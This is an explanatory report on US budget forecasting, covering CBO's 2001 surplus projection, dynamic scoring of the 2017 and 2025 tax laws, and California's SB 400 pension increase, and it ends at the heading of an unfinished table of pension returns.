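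### Warnings at the time

CBO's report included a chapter on how wrong its projections might be. CBO estimated about a 50% chance that errors in its economic and technical assumptions would put its projection for 2002 off by more than $97 billion, and the same chance of an error above $245 billion for 2006. It had made ten-year projections only since 1992, so it could not yet judge their accuracy, and it had just a few years of evidence for faster productivity growth. CBO also warned that relying on ten-year projections made Congress more likely to base decisions on numbers that turned out to be far wrong.

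In April, two months before the tax cut became law, Lansing pointed out how quickly the projections became less certain for later years. CBO estimated a 90% chance that the 2001 surplus would be within $131 billion of its projection. For 2006, the 90% range spanned $600 billion.

Labonte and Winters made a different criticism in March. They pointed to costs that the baseline rules left out but that Congress was likely to incur anyway:

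- Congress routinely renewed tax credits and other programmes when they expired. Doing so again would cost $181 billion over ten years.
- Without a change in the law, the share of taxpayers paying the alternative minimum tax would rise from 1.3% in 2000 to an estimated 15.7% in 2010. Preventing this would cost $125 billion.
- If discretionary spending kept pace with the economy instead of with inflation, it would cost an extra $906 billion.

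Allowing for some overlap between the first two, these costs came to more than $1.1 trillion before interest, over a third of the on-budget surplus. They would have arisen even if growth had matched the forecast. There was also little left to hold spending down. Congress had set legal caps on discretionary spending in the 1990s, but it had raised the cap for 2001 by $59 billion, and the caps were due to expire after 2002.

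### Where the $11.8 trillion went

*Changes in CBO's Baseline Projections Since January 2001* (Congressional Budget Office, 2011) compares the $5.6 trillion surplus that the agency projected in January 2001 with the $6.2 trillion in deficits that followed, including a projected deficit for 2011. CBO divided this $11.8 trillion swing into the effects of new laws and those of economic and technical changes. Technical changes are revisions that come neither from new laws nor from the economic forecast, such as unexpected changes in the tax that people pay on a given income.

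| Billions of dollars | 2002 | 2003 | 2002–2008 | 2009–2011 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | 313 | 359 | 3,215 | 2,395 | 5,610 |
| Effect of new laws | −150 | −364 | −3,939 | −4,581 | −8,520 |
| Economic and technical changes | −321 | −372 | −1,410 | −1,920 | −3,329 |
| Actual deficit | −158 | −378 | −2,135 | −4,106 | −6,239 |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

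New laws accounted for 72% of the swing. They increased discretionary spending by $2.9 trillion, reduced tax revenue by $2.8 trillion, and added $1.4 trillion in benefits and other mandatory spending, including $272 billion for a new Medicare prescription drug programme. Interest on the resulting borrowing added another $1.4 trillion.

More than half of the economic and technical changes came in the last three years, after the financial crisis. In 2009 alone, factors other than new laws left revenue $639 billion below the projection. The $1.4 trillion of changes before 2009 is therefore a better measure of how well the 2001 projection forecast the technology boom.

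CBO described its table as only a very rough approximation because it used the cost estimated for each law when Congress passed it and never corrected those estimates. For example, the table includes the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the bank rescue of 2008, at its original estimated cost of $189 billion, although CBO had lowered the estimate to $19 billion by March 2011. The table counts the difference as a technical change. If a tax cut cost more than CBO had expected, the extra cost would also be counted as a technical change and make the forecast look worse than it was.

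### Why revenue fell while productivity grew

Productivity growth exceeded CBO's January 2001 forecast, at least at first, staying above 3% a year until 2005, compared with 2.7% in the baseline. Yet economic and technical changes cut revenue by $308 billion in 2002 and $381 billion in 2003, or 14% and 16% of CBO's projections for those years.

The 2001 recession was far too small to explain shortfalls of this size. At the projected ratio of tax to GDP, losing $308 billion in 2002 would have required GDP to be about 14% below the projection. The recession cut output by only 0.6%. In 2002, the total loss from economic and technical changes was five times the loss in CBO's recession scenario and four times the loss in the pessimistic scenario, in which the productivity boom ended. In 2003, it was about 20 times the loss in the recession scenario.

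So most of the shortfall must have come from a drop in the tax the government collected per dollar of national income. Falling share prices contributed a lot to that drop. According to the Treasury, taxable capital gains fell from about $644 billion in 2000 to about $269 billion in 2002, and the tax on them fell from about $127 billion to about $49 billion. CBO had expected gains to fall by only 5% over those two years and to bring in $121 billion of tax for 2002.

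The gap of about $70 billion in capital gains tax explains less than a quarter of the 2002 revenue shortfall. CBO did not divide the rest by type of tax, so explanations of it are partly guesswork. Corporate profits probably mattered, because they are what remains after a company has paid everyone else and so vary more than other income. The highest earners' share of income may also have fallen below what CBO expected, since part of it came from options and bonuses that depended on the stock market. Some of the remaining shortfall may have come from tax cuts that cost more than CBO had estimated.

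An investor who sells a share for more than she paid owes tax on the profit, but that capital gain is not part of GDP because the sale produces nothing extra. Share prices depend on the profits that buyers expect companies to make, so in the late 1990s the government was collecting tax partly on productivity growth that investors expected but that had not yet happened. Some of that growth later happened, but not enough to justify the prices investors had paid, and many sold at a loss. This source of revenue could therefore collapse even while productivity kept rising.

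Fast productivity growth also added less to income than it had in the 1990s, when output per hour and hours worked both rose quickly. After the recession, companies produced more with fewer people, and the number of jobs kept falling until 2003. When a company makes the same amount with fewer workers, its output per hour rises, but the government loses the tax on the wages of the workers who left.

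By 2007 the gap had almost closed, and economic and technical changes reduced revenue that year by only $26 billion. Six years of productivity growth had contributed to the recovery, but so had rising share and house prices. Revenue from capital gains tax was back above its 2000 level. The forecast was close to the outcome partly by luck, because a second boom in asset prices had replaced the first, and revenue collapsed again two years later.

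### Whether the forecast failed or Congress spent the surplus

CBO's table allows a rough test of each explanation. If the economic and technical forecasts had been exactly right and Congress had passed the same laws, the projected $5.6 trillion surplus would still have become a deficit of about $2.9 trillion. If Congress had passed no new laws and the forecast errors had been the same, the government would have had a total surplus of about $2.3 trillion over the decade, although the budget would have been almost exactly balanced in 2002, 2003 and 2009.

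Over the whole decade, new laws mattered much more than errors in the forecast, but the errors mattered more at first. In 2002, economic and technical changes cost more than twice as much as new laws and were enough on their own to eliminate that year's projected surplus. In 2003 the two were about equal. New laws cost more in every year from 2004 onwards.

It is also hard to blame the 2001 projection for everything Congress did afterwards, because the government was already in deficit when Congress cut taxes again in 2003 and 2004 and created the Medicare drug programme in 2003. CBO originally estimated that these three laws would cost about $750 billion before interest. The 2001 tax cut, which relied most directly on the projection, accounted for about $1.3 trillion, or 11% of the swing.

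A good deal of the $8.5 trillion for new laws was not Congress spending a windfall. About $850 billion went to responses to the financial crisis: the 2008 tax rebates, TARP and the parts of the 2009 stimulus that CBO listed separately. CBO also counted all growth in discretionary spending above inflation as the effect of new laws. Some of that growth paid for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which nobody could have put in a baseline in January 2001. But $906 billion of it would have been needed just for discretionary spending to keep pace with the GDP that CBO projected. That part of the projected surplus came from the baseline rule that discretionary spending grows only with inflation, and Congress was never likely to save it.

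The best argument against the tax cut is that Congress sized it to fit the middle of the forecast. Including the interest CBO expected it to add, the law would cost about $1.7 trillion over ten years, just over half of the on-budget surplus in the baseline. In CBO's pessimistic scenario, published four months before Congress passed the law, it would have used up the entire surplus, including Social Security's share.

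## Dynamic scoring: counting the growth a tax cut is expected to cause

Congress sized the 2001 tax cut to fit growth already in CBO's baseline. Supporters of other tax cuts have argued that the cuts themselves would make the economy grow and repay some or all of their cost. To check such claims, Congress relies on CBO and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a committee of both chambers whose economists estimate the cost of tax bills.

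The usual estimate of a tax cut is a conventional score, which holds the size of the economy fixed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform* (2025) points out, it still allows for other changes in behaviour. If Congress cuts the tax on capital gains, for example, the score can assume that investors will sell more shares. A dynamic score adds the effects on growth and interest rates.

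### From a tax cut to a new path for GDP

In a working paper on the 2025 tax law, CBO (2026) explains how it makes these estimates, starting with incentives to work and invest. A lower tax rate on the next dollar of wages encourages people to work more. A business tax cut lowers the user cost of capital, which is the return an investment must earn before tax to cover tax and depreciation and still satisfy investors. More projects then meet that threshold, so firms invest more. The extra labour and capital raise the amount the economy can produce.

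A tax cut also gives people more money to spend, which raises output sooner but not for long. CBO estimates that an extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to output over a year. After two years the total has fallen to $0.50, partly because the Federal Reserve raises interest rates. For the 2025 law, CBO's estimates for 2025 and 2026 used only its model of demand. For each later year, CBO shifted another quarter of the weight to its model of long-run growth.

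CBO uses the new path for GDP to re-estimate wages and profits, and calculates the tax on them. It then accounts for the extra debt, estimating that each percentage point added to the debt ratio eventually raises the interest rate on ten-year government bonds by almost 0.02 points. Companies also have to pay more to borrow, and private investment falls by almost 0.1%, an effect economists call crowding out. Lower investment reduces GDP, which changes revenue and debt again, so CBO repeats the calculation until the changes become small.

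In a simplified example, GDP would stay at $30 trillion a year without a tax cut, and the government collects 20% of income in tax. Congress cuts taxes by $300 billion a year for ten years, so the conventional score is $3 trillion. In a model's forecast, the cut makes GDP 0.7% higher in every year. The extra $210 billion of output brings in $42 billion of tax a year, which offsets 14% of the cut.

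If the extra borrowing raises the average interest rate on the government's debt by 0.05 points, the added interest costs $15 billion a year, and only 9% of the cut is repaid. If the rate rises by 0.14 points, the added interest costs $42 billion a year and cancels all the extra tax revenue from growth. The government also pays interest on the $3 trillion it borrowed, whether or not the cut raises growth. Even with no rise in interest rates, GDP would have to be 5% higher from the first year for the cut to pay for itself, because it takes $1.5 trillion of income to produce $300 billion of tax.

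### The models and the assumptions that matter most

CBO uses two kinds of growth model, according to Roll Call's *Complex Models Determine Dynamic Scoring* (2015). In its Solow-type model, people decide how much to work and save based mainly on current conditions. In its life-cycle model, they plan over their whole lives.

JCT used three models for the 2017 tax law and took a weighted average of the results. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) describes how they differ:

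| Model | What people know about the future | What happens to rising debt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macroeconomic equilibrium growth | They assume that today's conditions will last | It can keep rising | 0.4 |
| Overlapping generations, with 55 age groups | They foresee wages, prices and taxes over their lifetimes | After 30 years the government changes benefit payments to stabilise it | 0.4 |
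| Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium | They are certain about policy for 2.5 years and unsure after that | The debt ratio becomes stable after ten years | 0.2 |

Foresight matters most when a tax cut is temporary, as most of the 2017 cuts for individuals were. People who know that their tax rate will go back up in 2026 do more of their work before then, while people who expect the low rate to last have no reason to.

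The assumption about debt is harder to defend. If debt grows faster than the economy for ever, the model has no solution, because the people in it are assumed to foresee the future and cannot make a sensible plan. Modellers therefore assume that a later government will stabilise the debt, although nothing in the bill requires this. JCT called these assumptions "counter-factual" and delayed the stabilisation so that it would have less effect on the first ten years.

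Estimates also depend on how much debt raises interest rates and how much foreigners lend. Foreign lending can finance part of a deficit and so limits crowding out. JCT's first model includes foreign lending, but its third does not.

### From 1981 to the current rules

The Reagan administration's economic plan of February 1981 forecast growth of between 4% and 5% a year from 1982 and a balanced budget by 1984. The economy shrank in 1982, and the government ran a deficit of $185 billion in 1984. Much of the forecast error came from a recession that the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation had brought on, so the error is weak evidence about whether lower tax rates raised growth in the longer run.

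The productivity record is better evidence on that question. Ethan Harris, a former Federal Reserve economist, reviewed it in Haver Analytics' *No Free Lunch for the Fed or the Treasury* (2026). CBO estimates show that productivity recovered after the 1982 recession and then faded, with no sustained improvement until 1995. Early work that Harris co-wrote at the New York Federal Reserve found that investment, productivity and labour supply had not responded to the policy changes. In a simple simulation, deficits crowded out enough investment to offset the benefits of lower tax rates and deregulation.

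Congress did not ask for regular estimates of such effects until 2003, when the House began to require JCT to analyse how tax bills would affect the economy. CBO also ran that year's presidential budget through several models. The effects on the deficit were small, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. These analyses did not change a bill's official cost.

In 2015 a new House rule required CBO and JCT to include economic effects in the official estimate for major legislation where practicable. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) found that the agencies had become better at this analysis but still produced almost all official estimates conventionally, and usually published dynamic results separately.

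The House rule applied to the 2025 tax bill, but the Senate majority had another way to control the bill's score. The Concord Coalition's *Budget Experts Across Partisan Divides Agree* (2025), a letter from specialists of both parties, objected that the majority planned to use a provision of the Congressional Budget Act to replace official scores with its own. That summer, Senate Republicans measured the bill against a baseline that assumed the 2017 tax cuts would never expire, so extending them was scored as costing nothing. This choice changed the score by trillions of dollars, far more than any mainstream estimate of growth effects.

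### The 2017 tax law

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. For five years, it let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately (full expensing), and it reduced most income tax rates until the end of 2025. CBO's *Cost Estimate for the Conference Agreement on H.R. 1* (2017), published on 15 December, put the conventional cost at $1,455 billion over ten years. The bill was large enough to require a dynamic score, but CBO said it was not practicable to provide one yet. When Congress voted on the final bill, it had dynamic analyses only of earlier House and Senate versions.

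JCT published its analysis of the final bill on 22 December, the day President Trump signed it. It expected GDP to be 0.7% higher on average over the decade, because people would work more and firms would invest more. The extra output would bring in $451 billion and higher interest rates would cost $66 billion, leaving a net gain of $385 billion that would offset about a quarter of the law's cost. JCT expected the boost to GDP to shrink to between 0.1% and 0.2% by the end of the decade, as the temporary cuts expired.

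Eleven days earlier, the Treasury had claimed that the plan would more than pay for itself. Its one-page *Analysis of Growth and Revenue Estimates* (2017) compared the president's budget forecast of 2.9% annual growth with an earlier projection of 2.2%. By the Treasury's estimate, the extra growth would raise $1.8 trillion, against a cost of $1.5 trillion.

JCT and the Treasury both used the figure 0.7, but the Treasury's implied an effect about ten times as large. JCT meant that the economy would be 0.7% bigger on average, while the Treasury meant that it would grow 0.7 percentage points faster every year, making it about 7% bigger after ten years.

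The memo did not use a model to show that the policies would cause this growth. It attributed about half of the increase to corporate tax changes. It attributed the other half to other tax cuts, together with deregulation, infrastructure and welfare reform that were not in the bill. By the Treasury's figures, growth from the corporate changes would raise about $1 trillion. To cover the remaining $500 billion, the other tax cuts would have had to produce about two-thirds of the other half of the growth.

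*Treasury Says GOP Economic Agenda Would Pay for Tax Cuts* (Davidson and Rubin, 2017) noted that the memo attributed the growth forecast to "Treasury", which includes political appointees, and only the revenue calculation to the department's tax staff. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, responded the same day with *Treasury Department Report Assumes Instead of Analyzing*, in which its president said that the memo "makes a mockery of dynamic scoring".

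### What the 2017 law did

Firms with an average tax change under the law increased their domestic investment by about 20% compared with firms that had no change. Economists found this by using corporate tax returns to measure how much the law had changed each firm's incentives. The headline rate fell by 14 points, but the tax on an extra dollar of profit fell by only about 10 points on average, and the change differed from firm to firm because of past losses, credits and foreign income. By comparing firms with large and small tax changes in the same years, the economists could separate the law's effect from other changes in the economy.

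This kind of comparison overstates the effect on the whole economy. If all firms expand at once, they compete for the same workers, which raises wages and makes further investment less profitable. Accounting for this lowered the estimated long-run rise in corporate capital from 13% to 7%. Estimates of the rise in corporate investment in the first years range from 8% to 14%, depending on the method.

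The business tax cuts should raise GDP by about 0.9% in the long run, which adds about 0.1 points a year to growth over a decade. By the same calculation, they should raise pay by about $750 a year per worker, compared with the $4,000 to $9,000 that the White House's economists had predicted. The estimate is generous in assuming that larger deficits do not raise interest rates. By a typical estimate, higher rates would cancel perhaps a fifth of the law's reduction in the cost of investing.

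Corporate tax receipts fell by about 40%, and in the economists' model they are still 41% lower after ten years. Faster growth recovers little of the lost revenue because investment rises too little and because firms deduct their new investment from taxable profit. Extra tax on wages and on payouts to shareholders offsets only 1.5% of the corporate loss in the first year and 6.3% in the tenth.

Corporate receipts jumped in 2021 and 2022. Perhaps because of the pandemic, profits had grown much faster than CBO expected in its first forecast after the law passed. The White House's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) cites the later revenue figures as proof that the law was affordable. By its account, real revenue in 2024 was as high as CBO had forecast for an economy without the tax cuts.

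That comparison counts everything that went better than CBO expected as an effect of the law. *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, a critique of CBO and JCT, reports that growth averaged 2.5% a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with 2.0% in CBO's 2018 forecast, which already allowed for the tax law. By CBO's rules of thumb, the faster growth in productivity and hours worked was worth about $1.1 trillion of revenue over a decade.

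This is almost exactly what the law cost in JCT's dynamic score. If the law caused all of the unexpected growth, it roughly paid for itself. But evidence from tax returns suggests that the business cuts together added about 0.1 points a year to growth, most of which CBO had probably included already. High immigration and pandemic spending also raised growth in those years. That growth would have lifted revenue above CBO's forecast even without the tax law, so revenue matching the forecast does not show that the law cost nothing.

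### The 2025 reconciliation act

Most of the 2017 income tax cuts were due to expire at the end of 2025. That July, Congress made them permanent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (also called the 2025 reconciliation act). The act also brought back full expensing for equipment, created tax breaks for tips and overtime, and cut some spending.

When CBO counted the economic effects of the bill that the House passed in May, its estimate of the cost rose from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion. American Action Forum's *CBO's Dynamic Score of the OBBBA* (2025) reports that annual growth would rise by about 0.04 percentage points, which would lower deficits by $85 billion over ten years. But higher interest rates would add $441 billion to the cost of the government's existing debt, according to Fortune (2025). CBO published the higher estimate almost four weeks after the House voted.

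The pattern held for the final act. CRFB's *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* reviews the estimate that CBO published in February 2026. CBO expected GDP to be 0.7% higher on average through 2034, the same gain that JCT had expected from the 2017 law, and private investment to rise by 1.2% on average. Growth would save $280 billion, while higher interest rates would cost $405 billion. The total cost came to $4.2 trillion including interest, compared with $4.1 trillion before these effects.

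The White House expected far more. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) estimated that GDP would be 4.6% to 4.9% higher within four years, and investment 7.3% to 10.2% higher. It projected that growth from the tax provisions would reduce deficits by $2.1 trillion to $2.3 trillion over a decade, and that deregulation and energy policy, which it said the act would enhance, would reduce them by a further $1.3 trillion to $3.7 trillion.

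CRFB compared CBO's figures with those of the Council and several research groups. A plus sign in the last column means the economic effects raise the act's cost.

| Estimate by | Effect on GDP | Effect of growth and interest rates on the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | +4.6% to +4.9% within four years | −$2.1 trillion |
| Tax Foundation | +0.7% in the long run | −$1 trillion |
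| Tax Policy Center | +0.5% | +$0.1 trillion |
| CBO | +0.7% on average | +$0.125 trillion |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | not given | +$0.42 trillion, before interest |
| Yale Budget Lab | −0.2% | +$1.6 trillion |

The Tax Foundation and CBO report the same GDP figure, but their estimates of the act's cost differ by more than $1 trillion. The Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of debt on interest rates. That one assumption, which is unrelated to how people respond to tax cuts, determines whether the economic effects raise or lower the act's cost.

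The Council's estimate differs from the others because the Council expects more growth. Its estimated effect on investment is at least three times CBO's highest figure for any year, which is 2.3% in 2027. The Council expected some of the gain to fade, leaving GDP 2.4% to 2.7% higher in the long run, according to *Hubris in Scorekeeping*, but that is still more than three times the long-run figure from the Tax Foundation or CBO. The evidence on the 2017 law makes so large an effect hard to believe. That law made a larger cut in the tax on new investment, at a time when corporate rates were higher, and it should raise GDP by less than 1%.

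### Whether official scores should include growth

A conventional score treats a bill's effect on economic growth as zero, which is rarely the best guess. It also doesn't show how much investment each provision produces, so it hides differences between bills that cost the same. Studies of the 2017 law found that cutting the corporate rate was the most expensive way to raise investment, because the lower rate also applied to profits from factories that firms had already built. Full expensing applies only to new purchases.

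Dynamic scores can also restrain Congress, as the 2025 estimates showed. A conventional score holds interest rates fixed, so it understates the cost of any bill that adds a lot of debt.

The most serious practical objection is that the estimate depends on choices economists disagree about. Changing the assumption about interest rates is enough to reverse its sign. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* criticizes CBO for not having warned Congress that the figure was uncertain, even though CBO was already reconsidering that part of its model within a month of the act's passage. The paper proposes that CBO and JCT rate their confidence in each part of a major score. The agencies' staff have objected that politicians would choose whichever number suited them.

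Estimates of growth effects are also an obvious target for political pressure, because nobody can check them before the vote. In 2025 the White House accused CBO of partisanship for refusing to forecast growth of 3% a year. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a Republican appointee who ran CBO during its 2003 experiments, responded in *Misunderstanding CBO*. He calculated that 3% growth would require productivity to grow 1.2 percentage points a year faster over ten years than it had before. Only six of the ten-year comparisons in the data, or 2.7%, showed a speed-up that large, and none was in this century.

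An official score helps limit this pressure, since CBO has to explain its method and anyone can compare the result with other models. The Treasury's 2017 memo included no model to examine. But CBO's timing weakens this protection, because in both 2017 and 2025 lawmakers cast important votes before the dynamic score of the bill in front of them was ready.

### Crediting the same growth twice

An economy can speed up because of a tax law, a new technology or both, but the national accounts record only the total growth. *Hubris in Scorekeeping* reports that, by CBO's 2025 figures, growth 0.5 points faster for ten years would reduce deficits by about $2 trillion, after allowing for higher interest rates. If growth did speed up by this much, one official might credit the tax law and treat $2 trillion of its cost as repaid, while another might credit AI and use the same $2 trillion to pay for a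 new benefit. The revenue would arrive only once, so deficits would be $2 trillion larger than planned, even though the growth forecast was right.

To avoid this, a forecaster has to estimate how the economy would perform with the technology but without the law, and then count only what the law adds. Suppose a company would have bought $100 million of servers for AI anyway, and full expensing persuades it to buy $110 million. Only the output of the extra $10 million counts as growth caused by the law. But the company deducts the full $110 million at once, so an AI investment boom raises the cost of the tax break in its early years.

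In its February 2026 outlook, CBO (2026) distinguishes the effects of the reconciliation act from those of generative AI. It attributes part of that year's faster growth to the act and expects AI to raise productivity growth later. It also separates out tariffs and immigration, which have slowed growth. Crediting the whole change in the forecast to one cause would therefore misread it.

The House Budget Committee (2026) came close to doing so when it summarised the same forecast. It said that "after enactment of the reconciliation law" CBO projected an economy 2.4% larger by 2035 than before. CBO's own estimate of the act's effect on real GDP was 0.7%. The committee did not say whether its figure included inflation, but CBO's account suggests that it did. CBO's forecast of real growth after 2026 was about the same as its previous one, while higher prices, mostly because of tariffs, had raised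 its projection of the economy's size in dollars.

The Treasury counted the same growth twice in its 2017 memo. It took its 2.9% growth rate from the president's budget, which had already used about $2 trillion of savings from faster growth to project a balanced budget by 2027. The Treasury then used revenue from that growth to pay for the tax cut.

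## Pension promises and assumed investment returns

Most US states promise their employees a defined benefit pension, which pays a set amount every year from retirement until death. The amount depends on the worker's age, length of service and late-career salary, not on the pension fund's investment returns. Novy-Marx and Rauh (2009), in *The Liabilities and Risks of State-Sponsored Pension Plans*, therefore treat each promise as a debt that taxpayers owe.

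A public pension plan's assumed return, the yearly gain it expects from its investments, affects both how much it has to save for the pensions it has promised and how much it reports owing.

### How the assumed return prices a promise

Suppose a fund owes a worker $100 in 20 years. The value of that promise today is the sum that would grow to $100 if the fund earned its assumed return every year:

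value today = $100 ÷ (1 + assumed return)^20

Economists call this discounting. The table also shows how much the fund would have to save at the end of each year to reach $100, and the funded ratio of a fund that already holds $24.

| Assumed return | Value today of $100 due in 20 years | Yearly saving needed | Funded ratio with $24 in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $21 | $2.19 | 112% |
| 7% | $26 | $2.44 | 93% |
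| 4% | $46 | $3.36 | 53% |

The fund in the last column has the same money and owes the same $100 in every row. If we assume an 8% return, it seems to have more than it needs, and if we assume 4%, only about half. If the government sets aside $21 because it expects 8% and the fund earns 6%, the fund will have $69 when the $100 is due, and taxpayers will have to cover the other $31.

An employer's pension contribution has two parts. The normal cost pays for the benefits that workers earn that year. The other part pays off any unfunded liability, the gap between what the fund owes and what it holds. When a fund has a surplus, the actuaries who calculate the contribution subtract part of the surplus from the normal cost. If the surplus is large, the employer may pay little or nothing for a while, which is called a contribution holiday.

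### How a boom produces a surplus

If a pension fund owes $100 billion, holds $100 billion and earns 20% two years in a row, its assets grow to $144 billion. If it assumes a return of 8.25%, the value of what it owes grows at that rate to $117 billion, leaving out new benefits and payments to retirees. The fund is then 123% funded, with a surplus of $27 billion.

If markets are then flat for three years, the fund still has $144 billion but now owes $149 billion, so the surplus is gone. Anyone who spent that surplus on higher pensions was counting on the fund to keep all of its unusual gains and earn 8.25% on top of them. This is less likely when the gains came from investors paying more for each dollar of company profit, because buyers who pay more for the same profits usually earn less afterwards.

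### California's Senate Bill 400

By 1999, the investments of the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), the largest public pension fund in the United States, had grown to $159 billion from $49 billion in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The pension gap*. Calpensions' *Pension reform* (2010) reports that CalPERS had earned between 15.3% and 20.9% in each of the previous four years, and that its plans for state and school workers were between 100% and 139.7% funded.

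A contribution holiday had already begun, with the state's yearly payment falling from $1.2 billion in 1997–98 to $766 million in 1998–99. Local governments whose plans CalPERS classed as "super-funded" could even use the surplus to cover their workers' own contributions (CalPERS 1999).

CalPERS then sponsored Senate Bill 400 (SB 400), which Governor Gray Davis signed in September 1999. *State Employee Compensation* (1999), by the legislature's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office, describes the new pension formulas. Most office workers had earned a pension of 2% of pay for each year of service if they retired at 60, and the bill lowered that age to 55. The rate for Highway Patrol officers retiring at 50 rose from 2% to 3%, so an officer with 25 years of service could retire at that age on 75% of pay instead of 50%.

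The new percentages also applied to years that people had already worked. An officer with 20 years of service and final pay of $80,000 gained an extra $16,000 a year for life when the law took effect, although nobody had made contributions for it. People who had already retired received increases of 1% to 6%.

CalPERS wanted higher benefits because inflation had cost some retirees up to a quarter of the buying power of their pensions, and because most local governments in CalPERS gave office workers better pensions than the state did. It told legislators in a 17-page brochure that the bill would need no increase over current employer contributions. Its board president, William Crist, promised that the bill would not cost "a dime of additional taxpayer money". CalPERS expected the state's payment to stay below the 1998–99 level of $766 million for at least ten years.

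Two changes in method helped to pay for the increase. CalPERS used a smoothed value for its assets, kept between 90% and 110% of their market value, so that contributions wouldn't jump with the market. In 1998 the smoothed value was at the 90% floor, so a tenth of the fund was in effect a cushion. As part of the package, CalPERS raised the smoothed value to 95%, halving the cushion. It also spread the surplus over 20 years instead of 30, so the state got the benefit sooner. CalPERS could have made both changes without raising pensions, but agreed to them only if the higher pensions passed.

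The table shows CalPERS's forecasts of the state's yearly payment, in millions of dollars, as the Legislative Analyst's Office published them that December.

| Fiscal year | Old benefits | SB 400 benefits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | 464 | 160 | −304 |
| 2000–01 | 345 | 105 | −240 |
| 2001–02 | 260 | 465 | +205 |
| 2004–05 | 115 | 395 | +280 |
| 2010–11 | 130 | 390 | +260 |

The promise of no extra cost was true only compared with the state's 1998–99 payment. CalPERS expected that payment to keep falling if benefits stayed the same. Over the twelve years of the forecast, SB 400 would cost the state about $2 billion more than the old benefits, even if the fund earned 8.25% every year.

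### The warning and the outcome

At a CalPERS board committee meeting in May 1999, an aide to the state treasurer asked what would happen if the bull market ended. Ronald Seeling, the chief actuary, worked out three cases. If investments earned 12.1% a year for a decade, the state would pay nothing. At 8.25%, it would pay about $650 million a year. He called the third case, a return of 4.4%, "fairly catastrophic". The committee discussed his figures for a few minutes and did not return to them.

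CalPERS's actuaries calculated that the state's payment would reach $3.9 billion a year in the 4.4% case. Legislators never saw that forecast, according to Calpensions' *How CalPERS-sponsored bill increased pensions* (2019), but Governor Davis's personnel director cited it in July 1999 to bargain for a slightly smaller pension increase for office workers. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 70 to 7.

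CalPERS earned an average of 3.1% over the next ten years, and in 2009 the state paid $3.9 billion. The Los Angeles Times calculated that the state's payments over eleven years were $18 billion more than CalPERS had projected. The payments kept rising after markets recovered. The state owes $9.9 billion for 2026–27, and its contribution for the Highway Patrol is 64% of pay, according to CalPERS's *State Valuation and Employer/Employee Contribution Rates* (2026). In 1999 CalPERS had expected contributions for all state workers to average under 3% of pay by 2010–11.

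CalPERS's plans for state workers were 79.2% funded in June 2025, leaving them $56.5 billion short. At the 6.8% annual return CalPERS now assumes, interest on that shortfall is $3.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the state's entire payment in 2009. Lowering the assumption from 8.25% to 6.8% also raised the estimated cost of benefits already promised. The present value of a benefit due in 15 years is 22% higher at the lower rate.

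CalPERS attributed 18% of the rise in the state's payments between 1997 and 2014 to SB 400 itself, 31% to payroll growth, 5% to other benefit changes, and 46% to investment results and to changes in assumptions, methods and contributions. An earlier CalPERS breakdown put the law's share at 27%. The causes overlap, because each extra dollar of pay costs more when it earns a larger pension. Even without the law, the state's payment would have risen far above the forecast for the old benefits, because that forecast relied on the same 8.25% return.

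In the first years, CalPERS fell short because share prices dropped, as had happened with capital gains tax revenue, and not because of the technology, since productivity was still growing fast. The state had to make up the shortfall then and again when share prices fell in 2008, and SB 400 had increased the pensions it had promised.

### The California rule

A private employer in the United States can usually reduce the pension its workers will earn from future work, as long as it pays what they have already earned. California's public employers have much less freedom. Talbot explains in *California Rule Survives in Modified Form* that, under the California rule, a public worker gains a right to the pension in place on the first day of the job, and the contract clause of the state constitution protects that right. The right covers the rest of the worker's career. A government that makes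 the pension worse has to give the worker a comparable new advantage, which usually cancels the saving.

*Alameda and the Road Ahead for the California Rule* traces the doctrine to *Kern v. City of Long Beach*, a case from the late 1940s. Other states have their own rules for pension changes, and some give workers less protection.

California's legislature therefore aimed its 2012 pension reform mostly at future employees. Those who started in 2013 or later get a less generous formula and have to work longer. The reform also banned retroactive increases and contribution holidays, the two ways California had spent its surplus in 1999. The reform saves money only as new employees replace those hired under the earlier rules. In June 2025 just over half of Highway Patrol officers still belonged to the older, more generous plan.

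Some parts of the reform did affect existing workers, who sued. In a case from Marin County, an appeals court held that workers had a right only to a "reasonable" pension, a standard that would have allowed much deeper cuts. *The Fate of Public Employee Pensions* describes the uncertainty that followed while the state Supreme Court considered the question.

The Supreme Court decided two cases on the reform without adopting the Marin court's approach. In 2019 it let the state stop selling workers pension credit for years they had not worked. In *Alameda County Deputy Sheriff's Assn. v. Alameda County Employees' Retirement Assn.* (Cantil-Sakauye, 2020), it upheld limits on the kinds of pay that count towards a pension. Under the revised test, described in At the Lectern's *Supreme Court validates some steps to limit public pension liability* (2020), a government may withhold the comparable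 advantage if its reason for doing so has some material relation to the theory and successful operation of a pension system.

The court upheld the limits because they stopped workers from inflating their pensions with unusual payments near retirement. It refused to abandon the rule, and Ross and Holtzman, in *Alameda County Deputy Sheriff's Assn. v. Alameda County Employees' Retirement Assn*, call the court "cagey" about when the rule will apply in future. Simply cutting the percentage of pay that existing workers earn as pension each year, to save money, would still be hard to defend.

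### Assumed and achieved returns across the country

CalPERS's assumption in 1999 was not unusually high. According to the Equable Institute, the average return assumed by US public plans fell from 8.1% when the financial crisis began in 2008 to 6.9% in January 2026. Most of the decline was gradual, and the average has barely changed in the last few years.

Public pension funds have earned their assumed returns over some periods but not others. The figures below come from NASRA, the association of the officials who run state pension funds; the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies the funds; and CalPERS.

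| Fund or group | Period | Yearly return achieved | Assumed return at the end of the period |
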